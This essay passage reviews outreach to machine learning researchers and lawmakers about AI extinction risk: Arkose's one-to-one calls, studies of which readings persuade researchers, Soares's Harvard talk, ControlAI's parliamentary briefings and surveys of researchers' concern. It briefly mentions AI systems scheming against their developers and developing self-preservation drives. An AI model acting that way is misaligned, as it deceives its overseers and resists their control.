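After the interviews, Gates ran the AI Safety Field Building Hub, which supported outreach to AI researchers. According to *Retrospective on the AI Safety Field Building Hub*, it closed after about six months as its FTX Future Fund money ran out. Gates later founded Arkose, a non-profit that offered one-to-one calls to experienced machine learning professionals and helped them get involved in technical safety research. No source shows that Arkose modelled its calls on Hobbhahn's post, and Gates had their own 97 interviews to learn from.

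Arkose held calls with 311 people between December 2023 and June 2025. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96 per cent of participants had only one. Arkose found 179 of these people by emailing people whose work had been accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. Its overall response rate was 2.3 per cent, so the people it spoke to may have been unusually open to the subject. Even so, Arkose, which has since closed, judged in an appeal for funding that 46 per cent of those it had reached by email knew nothing about AI safety before their call.

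With newcomers, Arkose first explained why people worry about large-scale risks from AI and then discussed technical research. Hobbhahn recommended starting with the research. Arkose did not compare different ways of opening a call, so its results cannot show which order works better. Apart from the order, its calls were much like the conversations Hobbhahn recommended. Arkose suggested research directions that suited each person's expertise, told people that they could publish safety research at leading conferences and get funding for it, and often discussed open grants with professors.

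Of the people who gave feedback straight after their first call, 78 per cent said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52 per cent of the 311 participants, or about 162 people, gave feedback, so about 126 people, or 41 per cent of all participants, reported an acceleration. If the 149 who gave no feedback had all reported one too, the share would be 89 per cent, but people who found a call useless had less reason to fill in the form.

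Most of the reported accelerations were small. After its first 161 calls, Arkose had answers from 86 people, who made their predictions just after a friendly conversation. About 62 per cent expected to become involved up to three months sooner, 14 per cent expected to do so between three and 12 months sooner, and three people (3.5 per cent) reported a significant change of trajectory.

There is much less evidence about what they did next. By the time of an earlier funding proposal, Arkose had held 223 calls and had 12 replies to a form it sent six months after a call. Five people had applied for new jobs because of their call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. When a reader later asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes and publications, it said that privacy concerns made it hard to share individual successes.

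The same proposal includes a rough test of Gates's belief that the interviewer matters. Victoria Brook, who replaced Gates as executive director in 2024, had a background in medicine and neuroscience and no Stanford position. Of the 38 people who gave feedback on Brook's calls, 76 per cent reported an acceleration, compared with 79 per cent for Gates. This suggests that a capable successor could get similar feedback without Gates's academic standing. It does not show that anyone could, because Brook already had experience in AI safety outreach and Gates reviewed some of the calls.

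Arkose estimated that each call cost about $1,000, including the organisation's other work. It acknowledged that one call might not be enough to get a mid-career researcher to change direction. It also worried about running out of people to contact. After Brook took over, the response rate to emails fell from 2.9 to 1.7 per cent. Arkose blamed this partly on having already contacted the most promising people and partly on Brook's time zone, which made calls with Americans harder to arrange.

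Arkose closed in 2025 because it could not raise enough money. It had sought at least $200,000 to continue for another year and applied to all the major funders of AI safety field-building. Several funders had said it was close to meeting their standard, but it got little or no feedback. Arkose could only guess that funders turned it down because they feared poor outreach would make senior researchers less interested in AI safety.

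## Which readings and talks change researchers' minds

Neither Hobbhahn nor Arkose tested different openings on comparable groups of listeners. Other studies have measured reactions to particular readings and to one public talk. These studies are small, and only one randomly assigned people to different materials.

### What researchers like to read

In December 2022, Gates and Collin Burns published a pilot study in which 28 machine learning researchers rated introductory materials on AI safety. Gates and Burns chose people at random from the 2021 authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The researchers scored each item from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative they found it. Together, the scores gave this order, starting with the favourite:

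1. Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* (the introduction and first three posts)
2. Vael Gates, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (a talk)
3. Sam Bowman, *Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns* (NLP, or natural language processing, is the branch of AI that deals with human language)
4. John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment*
5. Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine*
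6. Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (a talk)
7. Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*
8. Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (a talk)

Steinhardt's technical essays came first on all three questions. Cotra's and Carlsmith's long arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic came last overall. In written comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from other AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Gates and Burns had expected technical material to do well, and cited Hobbhahn's post as suggesting it would. They noted that effective altruists tended to like the three lowest-ranked items, and called for more introductions by machine learning researchers for their colleagues.

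A commenter pointed out that the study might not measure how well a text convinces people to take AI risk seriously. Steinhardt says little about risk, and most of that is in the last of the four posts, so an article on another subject could have won. Agreement is especially hard to interpret, because people readily agree with a text that makes no controversial claim. Gates and Burns did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind.

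Gates's talk is a partial exception to the pattern. It deals openly with existential risk, yet it came second, perhaps because Gates took researchers' objections seriously. The respondents probably also knew that Gates was running the survey, but Gates didn't think this had made them kinder, since they criticised the materials freely.

The authors' standing could also explain some of the ranking. Steinhardt and Bowman are machine learning researchers, unlike Cotra and Carlsmith. One reader suggested testing this by showing people the same texts under different authors' names. Without such a test, nobody can separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of the names.

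Readers also disagreed about what a good introduction should do. One hoped that an uncontroversial text would get researchers thinking about the subject and make them more receptive to arguments about extinction some months later. Another worried about choosing arguments because they are convincing rather than true.

### An experiment with four readings

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested whether a short reading changes opinions. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academic researchers, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked on AI safety.

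To write the questions, Field used the language model Claude to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned them into nine statements. One was "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Respondents rated their agreement with each statement before and after reading one of four passages, which the survey software assigned at random:

- an excerpt from Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, which summarises the worry about alignment
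- an excerpt from Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that mostly concerns other technologies
- an excerpt from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid scenario in the near future
- an article from the magazine *WIRED* about blocking malicious uses of AI, which does not mention AGI or extinction and served as the baseline

Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and no passage clearly changed opinions more than the others. They rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing, but it did not change their views measurably more than the *WIRED* article did. This supports the objection to Gates and Burns's study, because people can approve of a text without changing their opinions.

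Field suggests that the respondents had views of the world that were hard to shift. The study was also too small to detect a modest effect, since only 87 people, or about 22 for each passage, got past the reading to the final part. The reading took less than five minutes, and none of the passages presented a list of concrete technical problems, the kind of reading Hobbhahn recommended to researchers. The experiment shows that a few paragraphs are unlikely to transform opinions, but it doesn't show which opening is best.

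The answers people gave before reading are more informative. Of the respondents, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. In addition, 42 per cent thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

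Many respondents did not know the field's basic vocabulary. A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew it only by name. The same was true of instrumental convergence, the usual academic term for the idea behind instrumental incentives, for 63 per cent of respondents and 70 per cent of academics. Even so, 51 per cent of all respondents agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Plenty of people evidently find the idea plausible without knowing the term, which is a good reason to explain it in ordinary words.

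Respondents who knew AI safety terms were less likely to think the risks overstated. Field takes this as a sign that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity and that better explanations could reduce it. But the link was weak, with a correlation of −0.23 for instrumental convergence, and the causation could run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The sample also included safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the risks because of their work.

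One respondent complained that the passage they read "extrapolate[d] naively" from a graph, which they said nobody with a scientific brain would do. Hobbhahn's graph of increasingly large models could draw the same complaint.

### A talk that argued openly for extinction

Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, and co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He presented the book's argument at Harvard on 11 March 2026, raising extinction from the start. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. Kestin raised objections he had collected beforehand from colleagues and from people in AI safety.

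In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the audience's answers to the same questions before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies can develop it largely unimpeded, and people chose one of seven probability ranges.

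The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, or from 50 to 70 per cent if each range counts as its midpoint. This overstates the change, because the ranges are so wide that a few people changing their answers can move the median by 20 points. The mean rose by about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (54 of the 89) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher one and six a lower one.

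How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard or read about the arguments:

| Earlier exposure | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Only one person had heard nothing at all. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

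None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts were better able to appreciate Kestin's objections, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human data. The experts may also simply have heard Soares's arguments before. "Expert" refers only to how familiar people said they were with the debate, so these ten may not have been AI researchers.

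The event had no control group. People answered the second survey right after Soares's talk, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, even though the survey was anonymous. Nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted. Soares was also testing the effect of his own talk about his own book. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and they may have been less impressed than those who answered both.

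The audience also differed greatly from Hobbhahn's. They had chosen to attend an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only eight were faculty members or academic researchers, in unspecified fields. The results show that speaking openly about extinction can move newcomers who came to hear about it, but Hobbhahn was worried about putting off people who had not asked to hear about it.

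### The case for saying it plainly

Soares (2025) had already argued against cautious openings in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, claiming that listeners copy the speaker's attitude. They will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to treat it as a serious and sensible concern if the speaker does. By this reasoning, Hobbhahn could have helped make extinction seem an embarrassing subject by habitually not raising it until someone asked.

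Soares also thinks that people notice when a speaker's proposals do not match the danger the speaker has in mind. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. He argues that politicians took the bill for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, and that anyone who really expected everybody to die would hardly ask for annual reports. The governor vetoed the bill. A friend of Soares who had helped write it thought a slightly milder version might have succeeded. Soares admits that the episode fits both explanations.

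His main evidence is the response to advance copies of the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly and one gave qualified support. He also describes a dinner where he had encouraged the guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity.

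None of this involves academics. Soares writes that most of the people approached who work in AI declined to comment, and that group is the closest in his account to the researchers Hobbhahn was trying to reach.

Buck, a commenter, agreed that speakers should not seem ashamed but thought it was a mistake to treat a claim as obvious when the audience finds it contentious. Listeners may wonder if the speaker thinks they are stupid, and they lose an easy chance to say they disagree. Buck preferred to state the concern plainly while saying which parts were harder to accept. For example, the claim that AI is a huge deal needs less argument than the claim that an AI might want to take people's resources. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what listeners already believe, and said he did not want anyone to fake certainty.

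Another objection was that officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved, so a cautious speaker might have noticed the same change. Soares answered that officials' interest had already surprised him in the summer of 2023, and that blunt speakers deserved some of the credit for what followed. Progress in AI could also explain any change in how academics responded to Hobbhahn.

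Several commenters also pointed out that people can speak plainly without making the most extreme claim. Someone who believes the risk of extinction is real but uncertain can say so without apology. Hobbhahn held roughly this position in 2022. Soares's criticism applies better to a speaker who privately fears extinction but only talks about terrorists using AI. Hobbhahn liked to open with uncontrollability and deception, which are steps in the argument for extinction risk, but he also opened with misuse, which is a different danger.

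### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI, a British campaign group, found a way to mention extinction early without relying on the speaker's authority. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings between late 2024 and mid-May 2025 with more than 70 UK parliamentarians, including members of both Houses of Parliament and of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Most of them knew little about AI beyond using ChatGPT for simple tasks.

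García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI poses an extinction risk, because listeners ask how and a policy adviser may lack the standing to convince them. ControlAI's staff instead showed parliamentarians a 2023 statement by AI scientists and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. After the parliamentarians read the list of signatories, the adviser explained why those people were worried. García Martínez also avoided jargon and explained how AI systems work before describing how they might scheme against their developers. For evidence, ControlAI could use research that Hobbhahn had helped carry out at Apollo.

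One in three of the parliamentarians publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which acknowledges the extinction risk and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems. When the group started, people told it that no lawmaker would ever sign such a strong statement. García Martínez treats public support as better evidence than polite comments, because parliamentarians rarely tell a visitor that a meeting was a waste of time.

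ControlAI, a campaign group, reported these results about its own work and did not test its opening against another one. Parliamentarians who accepted a meeting may also have been more open than those who did not. Supporting a campaign is quite different from changing a research career, so the one-in-three figure is weak evidence of what academics would do. Machine learning researchers are also better able to question what famous signatories say. However, the comments in Gates and Burns's study suggest that researchers care who is speaking.

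Hobbhahn, Soares and García Martínez differ mainly over what to say first:

| Speaker | Suggested beginning | When extinction comes up |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn | A technical problem | Later, often when the listener asks |
| Soares | The danger the speaker really believes in | Immediately, if that is the danger |
| García Martínez | The 2023 statement and its signatories | Early, with experts as support |

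They agree more about how to treat the listener. Soares suggests telling a senator that they don't have to agree, and offering to explain the reasons if they are ever interested. One commenter noticed that his examples of good statements begin with "I", which leaves people free to make up their own minds. García Martínez recommends listening to parliamentarians' concerns and using gentle questions to bring out hidden assumptions. Hobbhahn similarly tried to explain the case for AI safety without recruiting anyone.

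Soares does not always follow this principle. He suggests asking dismissive people what they think they know that Nobel laureates and the most cited researchers do not, which an academic could easily hear as a demand to defer to authority. ControlAI ends with a clear request for public support, whereas Hobbhahn usually waited for people to ask what they could do.

### How worried researchers are now

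Surveys do not show a simple rise in researchers' concern since Hobbhahn's post. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the median respondent to the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave a 5 per cent chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as human extinction. In 2023, the medians were 5 per cent for most of the similar questions and 10 per cent for one, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The typical answer hardly changed, although ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

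Few researchers call extinction their greatest worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024 and asked what worried them most about AI. Of those who answered, 3 per cent named existential risk and another 4 per cent named alignment or control. Malicious use came first, with 11 per cent. This fits Hobbhahn's experience that people worry more easily about misuse. It is also consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

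More recent evidence suggests considerable concern, but it comes from different questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study from late 2025 in which 272 AI experts gave their judgements over three rounds. They thought 18 of 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far less than extinction. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

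In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Because signing was voluntary, we can't infer from their number what share of employees agrees.

The public debate has changed more clearly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that a resignation post by the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon drew more than 110 million views in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. In 2022 Hobbhahn could expect to be the first to raise the subject with a listener. Now, someone who starts with a technical problem may well find that the listener has already heard about extinction and wants to discuss it first.
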